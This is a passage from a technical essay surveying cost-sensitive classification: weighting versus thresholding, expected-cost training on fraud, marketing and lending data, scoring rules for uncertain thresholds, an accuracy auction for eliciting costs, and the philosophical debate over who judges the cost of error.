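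The theory predicts that, after calibration, the probabilities from weighted training will be less spread out than those from ordinary training. Gans suggests a test of this but doesn't run it. For each set of predictions, the test plots the average amount by which they exceed a cutoff k, counting zero for those below it, against k. If the two curves cross, the theory does not describe that case.

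### Users who can't apply the right threshold

The separation principle assumes that users turn probabilities into the best decisions without difficulty. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

To model such difficulties, Gans supposes that a user can either ignore a tool or make the effort to use it. The effort is proportional to the information the tool provides, measured in bits. Cost-sensitive training is better if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. Suppose a cost-agnostic model would improve decisions by 40 cents per case but require users to absorb an extra 0.1 bits. The simpler, cost-sensitive model is better for anyone who values their effort at more than $4 per bit, provided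 that both tools are worth using.

This reversal occurs only if users can't simplify the output themselves. Gans notes that the designer can often simplify it for them by training without costs and then displaying a recommendation or a few risk categories. A bank's software can compute 5/A for each payment and show only "check" or "let through", so users' inability to simplify the output gives the bank little reason to train with costs.

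Gans applies the same reasoning to language models. A filter that estimates whether an answer is acceptable is an ordinary classifier, and its operator can change the threshold without retraining it. Training on human feedback is different because it changes the model that writes the answers. It raises the probability of answers that score well on a model of human preferences, while a penalty keeps the new model close to the original. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

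old probability × exp(score/λ),

where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.6, training with λ = 0.1 raises the probability of the first to 95%.

Training a model on particular preferences helps users who share them, and Gans proves that it can't lower quality if the scores are right and the goal is fixed. But another user might rate the same two answers 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model would give that user an average of 0.52, compared with 0.7 before training and 0.9 for a system that generated both answers and picked the one the user prefers. Generating and comparing many answers takes time and computing power, so training on preferences may still be the practical choice. If the scores are wrong, stronger training can favour answers that score well but are not good.

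### What carries over to costs that vary by case

The experiments by Autor and colleagues used class-dependent costs. They note that their formulas also work when the costs depend on the input, but they don't test this. For a payment of A dollars, the weights are A − 5 for a fraud and 5 for a legitimate payment, and the best report is

(A − 5)·p / [(A − 5)·p + 5·(1 − p)].

Weighting turns a 1% risk into a reported 67% for a $1,000 payment and 3% for a $20 one. The bank can still recover the probability because it knows the amount. The statistical drawback of weighting also applies here and can be more serious, because payment amounts may make the weights far more unequal than 99 to 1.

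But weights that vary by case, unlike class weights, also direct learning towards the cases with the most at stake. At a payment's own threshold, weighting multiplies the gain from a small distinction by A/2, which is 500 for a $1,000 payment and 10 for a $20 one. Rescaling all the weights would still leave the first multiplier 50 times the second. A network with limited capacity might use more of that capacity on large payments, and an experiment in which every case has the same stake can't show whether this effect outweighs the drawbacks.

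Gans's theorem doesn't settle the question either. Suppose half of a bank's payments are for $20 and half for $1,000, and that in each group half the payments have a 0.1% risk of fraud and half have a 1.9% risk. Model C distinguishes the two risks only among the $20 payments, Model D does so only among the $1,000 payments, and each predicts 1% for the rest. Their predictions have the same spread, but Model C's save the bank nothing because it lets $20 payments through at either risk, while Model D's save it an average of $2 on each $1,000 payment.

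Gans recognises that comparing overall spreads may not be enough when users have other information at the time of the decision. Here, the cost-agnostic model would need the wider spread at every payment amount. The theory's learning cost also depends only on the overall spread, so the theory can't represent a model that trades accuracy on small payments for accuracy on large ones.

Kang and Mussmann, whose costs do vary by case, conclude that the value of weighting depends critically on whether the inputs predict the cost. In their artificial data, 50 features determined almost all of the cost. A bank that knows the amount of each payment can also predict the cost of a mistake well, but a bank authorising a hotel guest's card before the final bill cannot predict it as well.

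## What comparisons with case-by-case costs show

The X-ray experiments didn't give each patient a separate cost. Data on fraud, marketing and lending allow a separate cost for each case, because each case comes with an amount of money. But Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues point out in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* that researchers often compare a new cost-sensitive method only with a model that ignores costs. This comparison can't show whether the costs should be used to train the model or to make decisions from its predictions.

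### Training on the expected cost

Höppner and colleagues use the expected cost itself as the training loss. They treat the model's output q as the probability that the bank checks a payment. With a $5 check and a true risk p, the average cost is

5q + p·A·(1 − q) = p·A − (p·A − 5)·q.

For a $1,000 payment with a 3% risk, the expected loss is 30 − 25q, where q is the model's output. Because the loss is linear in q, the best output is 1 when a check is expected to save more than it costs and 0 when it isn't. A model trained this way learns to make decisions but doesn't estimate risk, much like a support vector machine.

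In a logistic model, this loss is S-shaped and not convex. On simulated data, Höppner and colleagues found that very different coefficients could give almost the same cost, which makes the minimum hard to find. They therefore start from the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression and add a lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the coefficients. They also built the loss into XGBoost, a gradient boosting program that adds decision trees one at a time, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

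Researchers compared logistic regression and boosting trained with the new loss against the ordinary versions of both models, and applied each payment's own threshold to all four. The first data set was the card payments from the scikit-learn tutorial. On test halves of about 141,000 payments each, the new loss saved an average of €2,006 with logistic regression and €169 with boosting. The €169 saving is less than the cost of missing two €100 frauds.

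The gains were larger on 31,763 transfers from a bank, where a third of the frauds exceeded €5,000. The new loss saved €0.62 per transfer with logistic regression and €3.25 with boosting. The boosting savings equal about ten €5,000 frauds in each test half. The cost-sensitive logistic regression saved the most money of the four models but had the worst F-measure. Höppner and colleagues don't report recalibrating the ordinary models, so the thresholds for those models may not have worked as well as they could.

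### Nine data sets, three losses and nine decision rules

Vanderschueren and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study by Höppner, tested training losses and decision rules in every combination. They used nine public data sets, with cost matrices from earlier papers:

| Task | Cases | Positive | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (Kaggle) | 282,982 | 0.16% | Amount | 10 |
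| Card fraud (IEEE) | 590,540 | 3.5% | Amount | 10 |
| Charity letters | 191,779 | 5.1% | Gift | 0.68 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 11.7% | Expected interest | 1 |
| Telephone customers leaving | 7,032 | 26.6% | 12 monthly bills | 2 monthly bills |
| TV subscribers leaving | 9,379 | 4.8% | Supplied with the data | Supplied with the data |
| Loans (three data sets) | 18,917 to 112,915 | 6.7% to 22.1% | Depends on the loan | Depends on the loan |

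The models compared were logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting. Each was trained with log loss, log loss weighted by the cost of a mistake, or the expected-cost loss. The nine decision rules included a 50% cutoff, a single cutoff tuned to minimise cost on separate data, and each case's own threshold, with and without recalibration.

The main measure was savings: 1 minus the model's cost divided by the cost of the cheaper blanket policy, which is to treat every case as positive or every case as negative. Savings of 0 mean that the model was no better than that policy. The averages over the nine data sets were:

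| Model | Training loss | 50% cutoff | One tuned cutoff | Own threshold | Own threshold, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Log loss | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Log loss | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
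| | Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Boosting | Log loss | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Weighted log loss | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that the decision rule generally matters more than the training loss. With log loss, replacing the 50% cutoff with each case's own threshold raised savings by about 0.3 for all three models. When each model used its best rule, changing the loss changed savings by at most 0.04. The highest savings, 0.41, came from a network and a boosted model trained without costs.

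The size of the first effect depends on the starting point, because a 50% cutoff is a very poor rule for a model trained without costs. Models trained with costs did well even at 50%, with savings between 0.32 and 0.40. The results therefore show that costs must be used in either training or the cutoff, and that the choice between the two matters less. For logistic regression, training on expected cost did slightly better than adjusting the cutoff alone (0.38 against 0.36). This fits the theory that simple models gain more from cost-sensitive training, which Finocchiaro and colleagues also found to help linear models on small samples. But a difference of 0.02 in an average over nine such different data sets is weak evidence.

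The worst results in the last two columns came from using the costs twice. Scores from weighted training already reflect the costs, so the right cutoff is 50%. If the bank instead applies the 0.5% threshold to such scores for $1,000 payments, it will check every payment with a true risk above about 0.0025%, a cutoff 200 times too low. Recalibration raised the savings of the weighted logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.36. It did not help the models trained with log loss, whose probabilities were apparently good enough already.

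*Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, examines whether training needs individual costs or can use their average for each class. At a 50% cutoff, training with individual costs gave higher savings for five of the six cost-sensitive models and equal savings for the sixth. But when the larger study recalibrated the same models' probabilities and used each case's own threshold, training with average costs was better for four models and worse for only one. Training with individual costs therefore seems to help mainly by making up for a decision rule that ignores them.

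Some of the nine data sets were poor tests of the methods. For the telephone customers, the ratio of the two costs is the same for everyone, so every customer has the same threshold of 2/14, or about 14%, and individual thresholds can't improve on a common one. On the charity data, the cost-sensitive models barely distinguished donors from non-donors, and on average they did no better than writing to everyone, a policy that Zadrozny and Elkan's methods had beaten by thousands of dollars.

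The study also used the same cost matrices for training, decisions and scoring, so it does not show what happens when a bank gets the costs wrong. All the data were tables of features, and the networks were small. The study did not test cost-sensitive trees, whose questions are chosen using costs. In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) state that such trees had given the highest savings among earlier methods that used costs in training, and they propose combining many of them.

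### When a bank can check only a few payments

A threshold doesn't limit how many payments the bank checks. If its staff can check only 100 a day, the bank needs to find the 100 most worth checking, so how it ranks the payments matters more than the threshold. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *A New Perspective on Classification*, using 14 data sets and a capacity that varied randomly but was typically about 100 cases.

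In this study, the training loss made a clear difference to average profit. On a scale where a perfect ordering should score 1, ordinary boosting scored 0.21, boosting trained on expected cost scored 0.29, and a method trained to put the most profitable cases first scored 0.36. But the researchers ranked cases by the ordinary model's probabilities alone, without multiplying by the money at stake, so a risky $20 payment could rank ahead of a $3,000 one.

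Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, supplies the missing comparison. Weighting frauds by their amount usually also increases the total weight on frauds, so a gain could come from either change. Wu therefore kept the total fixed and changed only how the weight was shared among the frauds. Wu trained boosted trees on the earliest 60% of the IEEE payments and tested them on the latest 20%. If the bank checks the 1% of payments that rank highest, the results are:

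| Training weights for frauds | Ranking | Share of fraud money caught | Share of flagged money that was fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score | 18.8% | 89% |
| Equal | Score | 15.5% | 89% |
| Same total, shared by log of amount | Score | 18.0% | 89% |
| Amount | Score | 24.2% | 68% |
| None | Score × amount | 38.4% | 33% |

Ranking cases by the ordinary model's score multiplied by the amount caught about twice as much fraud money as ranking by the score alone, without any retraining. Dividing the weight according to the logarithm of the amount worked better than dividing it equally, but no better than using no weights. On a second, synthetic data set, every trained model caught at least 99% of the fraud money, which left almost no room for improvement.

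The last column shows that the new ranking flags many large legitimate payments. This would be a problem if holding up a large payment did more harm than holding up a small one, but not for a bank that pays $5 for each check regardless of the amount. As a compromise, Wu suggests multiplying the score by the square root of the amount, which caught 33.5% of the fraud money and kept more of the model's ability to rank frauds first. Wu's scores were not calibrated, so neither product is an estimate of the expected loss.

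### A gain from training a transformer with costs

The strongest recent evidence for cost-sensitive training comes from *From Prediction to Decision* (2026), by Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues. The researchers, who work at U.S. Bank, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next item in sequences of card payments, including whether each payment was fraudulent. The data were 24.4 million synthetic payments by 2,000 simulated customers, and about 0.11% of the test payments were fraudulent.

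After this ordinary training, Golgoon and colleagues trained the network for about another hour on expected cost. The loss is linear in the predicted probability, as in the work of Höppner and colleagues. An added penalty keeps the new predictions close to the old ones, so the outputs don't all go to 0 or 1. They then applied each payment's own threshold to both versions of the network.

The ordinary network achieved 70.4% of the possible improvement over approving every payment. The cost-trained network achieved 76.4% and did better in all ten runs. Better calibration can't explain the whole gain, because the most flexible method of recalibrating the ordinary network reached only 72.6%. The cost-trained network was less well calibrated, but it was better at ranking frauds ahead of legitimate payments. Its average precision, a measure of that ranking, was 0.738, compared with 0.690 for the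 ordinary network.

It also kept its lead when the cost of a false alarm changed after training. Golgoon and colleagues multiplied that cost by factors from a quarter to eight and recalculated the thresholds each time. The new thresholds worked because the penalty had not distorted the probabilities too much.

The estimated gain is about $12 per 1,000 payments. The cost matrix used for this estimate credits the bank with the full amount of a fraud it catches and also charges it the full amount of a fraud it misses. If catching a fraud only avoided the loss, the bank would gain roughly half as much.

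The source of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, Golgoon and colleagues don't report training the ordinary network for the extra hour on its original loss. The extra training alone may have helped, since all the other networks that received it also had a higher average precision than the original. Second, the rival networks' scores were far too high for the thresholds applied to them, because of the same double counting that hurt weighted log loss in the nine-data-set study. These networks were trained with frauds weighted by about 900 to 1, or oversampled to the same effect, and gave worse results than approving every payment. Recalibration might have removed much of the difference, since the oversampled network ranked payments almost as well as the cost-trained one, with an average precision of 0.724.

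The same method brought no improvement in predicting which customers would leave a bank or which loans would default. Under the cost matrices for those tasks, the best policy was to intervene in almost every case. The ordinary model already achieved 92% and 86% of the possible improvement, so a different loss function could change little.

### Costs from votes, measurements and ratings

Kang and Mussmann study decisions whose costs have no price attached. They start from a number Δ, the benefit of choosing +1 instead of −1 for a particular case. The correct label is the sign of Δ, and the cost of a mistake is its absolute value. Their cost-weighted error rate, which they call normalized excess cost, is the share of the maximum possible cost that a classifier's mistakes incur. Random guessing scores 50% on average. For the toxic comments, Δ comes from the annotators' votes. It can also be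 the distance of a measurement from a cutoff, or of a rating from the middle of its scale. The standard classifiers had these results:

| Task | Source of Δ | Error rate | Normalized excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys | Votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Seven-point rating | 11.7% | 10.4% |
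| Artificial data | Linear formula plus noise | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The blood-pressure task uses health records of 7,455 people. The classifier predicts from age, gender, ethnicity and body mass index whether a person's systolic pressure is above 130. A mistake costs the distance between the reading and 130, so calling a reading of 131 normal costs 1 and calling a reading of 170 normal costs 40. This is Scott's problem with an outcome and a cut-off, so the best decision depends on the average pressure, not on the more probable label. Suppose people with certain features have a 60% chance of a reading of 125 and a 40% chance of 150. Most of them are below the cut-off, but labelling them "normal" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 20 = 8 per person, while labelling them "high" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 5 = 3.

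One might therefore expect a model trained on Δ to do better than one trained on labels. Kang and Mussmann tried this with a regression that predicts Δ and uses its sign as the label. They also tried weighting, costing and a threshold based on Elkan's rule. The normalized excess costs, in per cent, were:

| Method | Comments | Blood pressure | Turkeys | Plants | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
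| Log loss | 1.76 | 14.83 | 4.16 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
| Weighted log loss | 1.79 | 14.46 | 3.55 | 11.08 | 0.40 |
| Costing | 2.34 | 14.48 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Regression on Δ | 1.91 | 14.58 | 3.62 | 10.56 | 0.26 |
| Elkan's threshold | 1.77 | 15.29 | 3.67 | 10.38 | 0.56 |

No method beat log loss on every real task. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 0.9 points for blood pressure and 0.6 for turkeys and plants. Drawing high-cost cases more often, or discarding low-cost ones, did not consistently help. Regression clearly helped on the artificial data, where it cut the excess cost by about half.

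This fits Kang and Mussmann's explanation that costs help in training when the inputs predict them. If the average cost of a mistake is the same for every input and both labels, weighting examples by cost doesn't change the best rule and only makes the training data noisier by reducing the effective sample size. But Kang and Mussmann did not measure how predictable the costs were in the real data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

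Better features helped more than cost-sensitive methods did. The image classifiers in the table above kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear rule on its output. Retraining the whole network lowered the excess cost on turkeys from 4.2% to 2.3%, a much larger gain than any cost-sensitive method achieved with fixed features. On plants, weighting raised the excess cost with fixed features but lowered it after retraining, from 9.3% to 8.8%. This may be because the retrained network learned features that predict the cost, though the difference is small compared with the margin of error.

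Measures that correct for class imbalance were a poor substitute for the costs. On the toxic comments, the methods' ranking by a version of the F-measure that emphasises missed positives was almost unrelated to their excess costs, with a rank correlation of 0.02. The rarer label tended to have the less clear-cut cases, so methods that did well on it did not necessarily avoid the costly mistakes.

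The costs depend on choices that the data can't determine. Converting votes into costs in a different way reduced the excess cost on toxic comments from 1.8% to 0.9% but barely changed the ranking of the methods. The plant ratings came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of human annotators. When Kang and Mussmann compared language-model ratings with human votes on samples of the other tasks, the correlation between the two sets of costs was only 0.25 for turkeys and 0.09 for comments.

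## Costs that are uncertain, private or a matter of judgement

In the comparisons on fraud, lending and marketing data, each cost came from a formula. Developers often have no such formula. Prices or rules may change before the model goes into use. Patients may know better than their hospital what a needless operation would mean to them. People may also disagree about how bad a mistake is even when they agree on its consequences.

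### Averaging over thresholds

If the costs are still uncertain at the time of the decision, only their averages matter. Suppose a missed fraud costs $200 and holding up an honest customer is equally likely to cost $5 or $45. A false alarm costs $25 on average, so the threshold is 25/225, or 11%. If users instead learn the costs after the model is trained but before they decide, their threshold will be either 2.4% or 18%, and the model has to work well at both.

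Suppose the developer knows nothing about the threshold c and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. As before, a miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. A user who receives the forecast q acts when c is below q, so a positive case incurs a cost at every threshold above q and a negative case at every threshold below it. The average costs are

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2 for a positive case,

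∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q²/2 for a negative case.

The average cost is half the squared error of the forecast, whether the case is positive or negative. A forecast of 0.9 has an average cost of 0.005 if the case is positive and 0.405 if it is negative. Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

Few users have thresholds that range evenly from 0 to 1. In the payment example, every payment above $100 has a threshold below 5%, a range that receives only 5% of the weight. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers raised this objection in 2017 about medical tests, and Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation, in which 20% of patients have a disease. One test finds 95% of the sick but gives half of the healthy a false alarm. Another finds only half of the sick but gives just 5% of the healthy a false alarm. The average costs per patient are:

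| Policy | All thresholds | Thresholds from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| Treat nobody | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Treat everybody | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Over all thresholds, the sensitive test is worse than treating nobody. In the range that doctors would consider, it is the best of the four. (The published scores are twice these averages because they omit the factor of one half.)

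Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range from a to b. Let clip(z) be z moved to the nearest point in that range. The average cost of a forecast q for a case with label y, now written as 1 or 0, is

[(y − clip(q))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

Experts only have to name the lowest and highest thresholds they consider reasonable. The score ignores differences between forecasts that are both above or both below this range, because those differences never change a decision.

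The choice of threshold range can change which model looks best. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer her the drug tamoxifen, with thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% all in contention. Flores and colleagues compared three ordinary models with one whose training they had adjusted to a threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had a much higher squared error over all thresholds (0.042 against 0.026), but its cost between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than the others'.

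This result supports cost-sensitive training less than it seems to. Converted to average costs per woman, the scores in that range are about 0.025 for the ordinary models and 0.020 for the adjusted one. The average cost of treating everyone would be at most 0.023, the average threshold. The ordinary models therefore did worse than treating everyone, which suggests that their probabilities were poorly calibrated at low risks. Recalibrating them might have closed the gap with the adjusted model.

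### Training on a distribution of costs

A developer can also train a model on an average over possible costs. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, start from a probability distribution for the stake B and the threshold C. For a forecast p and a label y, the expected cost has the slope

(p − y)·w(p), where w(p) = E[B | C = p]·f(p)

and f is the probability density of C. An algorithm that follows slopes can therefore minimise the expected cost directly, although the cost of any single decision is a step function.

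The weight w(p) depends on both how likely the threshold p is and how much is at stake there. If half of a bank's payments are for $20 and half for $1,000, thresholds of 25% and 0.5% are equally common, but the 0.5% threshold gets 50 times the weight.

A convenient choice for w is the Beta family, in which w(p) is proportional to

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1).

If the stake doesn't depend on the threshold, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and larger values of α and β represent less uncertainty. An expert who expects a threshold of 5%, give or take about two percentage points, could use α = 5 and β = 95. Setting α and β to 1 makes all thresholds equally likely and gives squared error. Log loss is the limit as both approach 0, and the 0-1 loss is the limit as both grow equally large. Hepburn and colleagues also concentrated a proper loss near chosen thresholds, but here the shape of the loss represents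 a belief about costs.

*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) reports that the best training loss was rarely the one that matched the distribution of costs used for scoring, although one would expect it to be. The experiments used six pairs of image classes, such as birds and frogs, with enough noise added to keep accuracy below 90%. Komisarenko trained networks with 63 Beta losses and scored them under 99 distributions of costs. The loss with α = β = 25 was among the ten best in 53% of the comparisons, more often than any other loss. It puts nearly all its weight on thresholds between about 35% and 65%, yet it usually worked well even when the costs implied other thresholds.

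Komisarenko then compared this loss with log loss and two common variants of log loss. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, and focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already classifies confidently. The Beta loss had the lowest cost under most of the 99 distributions, especially those with fairly balanced costs, but often did not when the costs were very unequal. It also tended to improve accuracy. On birds and frogs, its accuracy averaged 74.7% over 20 runs, compared with 72.2% for log loss.

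The evidence for this loss is limited. Komisarenko chose it using validation images from the same six pairs. On three medical data sets not used in that choice, it was slightly more accurate than log loss on two and 2.5 percentage points less accurate on the third. Over all nine data sets, its advantage in accuracy was statistically significant against log loss but not against the two variants.

Komisarenko's more general finding, that the matched loss is often not the best one to train with, agrees with the X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues and the music experiment of Hepburn and colleagues. The costs in Komisarenko's experiments had the same distribution for every image, so the finding may not hold for payments whose amounts are inputs to the model.

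These losses also measure only the average cost. Komisarenko notes that uncertainty is often greatest for the most expensive errors, which may be rare in the data because people try to avoid them. Averaging over an assumed distribution does not make up for this lack of data.

Sometimes nobody can state a distribution of costs, but records show how past decisions turned out. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) train a small neural network to adjust a standard score to agree with the profits from decisions. They allow only adjustments that keep the score proper, so that honest forecasts still do best. Perfect agreement is possible only for some pairs of scores. They tested the method on predictions of quantities, such as demand for a product, and it remains untested for classifiers.

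### Choosing a measure

Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on whether the user can decide each case separately or must act on a fixed number K of cases, and whether the developer knows the threshold, or K, when choosing the model.

| | Known in advance | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Net benefit | Squared error or log loss, over a plausible range |
| Fixed number of cases | Precision or recall among the top K | AUC |

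Net benefit, a measure from medicine, is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus c/(1 − c) times the share that are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

The advice for a fixed K follows from a short calculation. Suppose a data set contains P positive cases and a model flags K cases, of which T are positive. It raises K − T false alarms and misses P − T positives, so the total cost is

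c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T.

Only T depends on the model, so the best model is the one that flags the most positives, whatever the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the same amount is at stake in every case, so it is unsuitable for a bank. In Wu's experiment with card payments, a bank that chose its ranking by precision would have picked one that caught less fraud by value.

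The survey by Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, and that researchers rarely used the measures recommended for uncertain thresholds. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% of papers with binary classifiers reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers overall, and fewer than 5% at ICML, evaluated a classifier with a proper loss.

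Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, extracted these figures. A stronger model checked the papers that used binary classifiers, and Flores and colleagues checked a handful by hand. The stronger model's answers also suggested that nearly all the papers concerned separate decisions, which would make AUC a poor measure for them. Flores and colleagues left that result out of their main figures because it required more complex reasoning. Their claim that researchers use the wrong measures is therefore less certain than their count of the measures used. Many papers also test methods on standard data sets that aren't tied to a real decision, so the mistakes have no actual cost.

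Someone who knows the average costs but not the individual ones could use weighted accuracy, which *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* defines as

[w·TP + (1 − w)·TN] / [w·P + (1 − w)·N].

TP and TN are the numbers of correctly labelled positives and negatives, P and N are the totals, and w is the average cost of a miss divided by the sum of the average costs of a miss and a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm and 20 of 100 cases are positive. A model that labels everything negative has an accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of 31%. A model that gets 15 positives and 50 negatives right has an accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%.

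When costs depend only on the class, weighted accuracy ranks models in exactly the same order as cost does. The paper tested whether this also holds when costs differ between cases, using simulated data on customers leaving a telephone company and borrowers failing to repay. In samples of 200 cases, it labelled a random subset of each size from 0 to 200 as positive, then compared the ranking by weighted accuracy with the ranking by true cost. The two rankings agreed closely for almost every combination of class proportions and average costs.

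The agreement broke down when 2% or fewer of the customers brought in more than about 60% of the revenue, as would be the case for a bank with a few enormous payments. The agreement remained fairly strong when the largest customers brought in less than 40% of the revenue or made up at least 5% of all customers.

The test was also easy, because its predictions were random and differed mainly in how many cases they flagged, which affects the true cost and the weighted accuracy in much the same way. Choosing between two trained models that flag similar numbers of cases is harder, because the difference in cost then depends more on which cases each gets wrong.

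### Bidding for correct predictions

Sometimes only the people whom the predictions concern know the costs. If a hospital asked patients how much a correct diagnosis was worth to them and gave more weight in training to those who named higher values, every patient would have a reason to exaggerate. If they all named the highest possible value, the weights would be equal and the hospital would be training for accuracy alone. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) propose an auction designed to give people a reason to answer honestly in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*.

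Each person in the training data bids an amount for a correct prediction. The system trains a classifier with the bids as weights, so an honest set of bids leads it to minimise the total value lost through mistakes. It then sets prices as follows:

- Anyone with a wrong prediction pays nothing.
- Anyone with a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, given everyone else's bids.

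Suppose three people have identical inputs, so any classifier must give them the same label. Anna and Ben are positive and bid $10 and $15, while Carla is negative and bids $20. The positive label wins by $25 to $20. Anna pays $5 and Ben pays $10, the lowest amounts each could have bid without the positive label losing. If Carla had bid $40, the negative label would have won and she would have paid $25, the sum of the other two bids. Training for accuracy would have chosen the positive label in both cases, because two of the three people are positive.

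Bidding honestly is the best strategy because a person's bid affects whether they get a correct prediction but not the price they pay. At Carla's price of $25, someone who values the prediction at $20 could get it only by overstating its value, and would then lose $5. Someone who values it at $40 gains $15 and can't lower the price by bidding less.

This argument requires that a higher bid never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Sadi and colleagues prove this for standard losses. For any fixed model, the total training loss is linear in one person's bid, with a slope proportional to the model's loss on that person. The lowest achievable loss is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave and its slope never increases as the bid rises. The chosen model's loss on that person therefore never increases either.

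Few people have to pay if the classifier is linear and its training penalizes large weights. Removing one person from a data set of m people then changes anyone's score by at most a constant divided by m. Only people whose scores are within that distance of the boundary could have needed their bids to get a correct prediction. As m grows, this band around the boundary narrows at the same rate as the number of people increases. Under mild conditions on the data, the expected total of all payments therefore stays below a constant, however many people take part.

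Total payments can be much larger with other methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each case by a vote among the k most similar cases, so each bid strongly influences a few predictions, however large the data set is. If similar people sometimes have different labels, total payments grow at least in proportion to m.

Sadi and colleagues tested the auction on American census data, using invented values based either on hours worked or on the label itself. Weighting by these values raised the total value of correct predictions by up to 5% when they were based on hours worked. When they were based on the label, the gain reached 23%, while accuracy fell by 21%. At most 20 of the simulated bidders paid. No real people placed bids, so the experiments don't show whether people would understand the auction or bid honestly.

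The auction also requires the true labels of everyone who bids, to determine whose predictions are correct. A hospital that already has a patient's diagnosis could tell the patient directly. The scheme makes more sense when the benefit depends on the classifier's output, for example because another institution acts on it.

Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people can't afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them. Two patients may stand to lose equally from a wrong diagnosis, but if one can bid $10,000 and the other only $50, the auction would give the first 200 times as much weight.

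Having few payers doesn't resolve this objection, because every bid affects the classifier whether or not the bidder pays. Wealthier people's bids also continue to affect later users, who neither bid nor pay but receive predictions from the same model. If poorer people tend to have different inputs, the model will make more of its mistakes on people like them.

Sadi and colleagues suggest that the system could subsidise the payments. But refunding each person's payment in full would remove the reason to bid honestly, and a fixed grant to everyone would reduce the difference in what people can afford but not eliminate it. Payments could take a form other than money, such as a deliberately less useful service, but they would still be a loss to the person who makes them.

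### Who decides what a mistake costs

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether someone who assesses evidence must also judge the costs of error. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid it. They accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In classification terms, anyone who chooses a label needs a threshold that depends on the costs of error.

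Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide which hypotheses to accept. The same hypothesis can guide many decisions with different costs. A batch of vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children, so being wrong about its safety has no single cost. Cost-agnostic training divides the work in the same way, and Gans's separation principle gives conditions under which such training also leads to better decisions.

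Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that assigning a probability to a hypothesis does not involve accepting a second hypothesis about the probability.

Decision theory supports Jeffrey on this point, at least for a single decision. If a payment's risk of fraud is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the expected loss is the same as for a risk known to be 1%, so the bank needs only the average. But someone still has to decide whether collecting more data before reporting that average is worthwhile, and that depends on what a wrong decision would cost.

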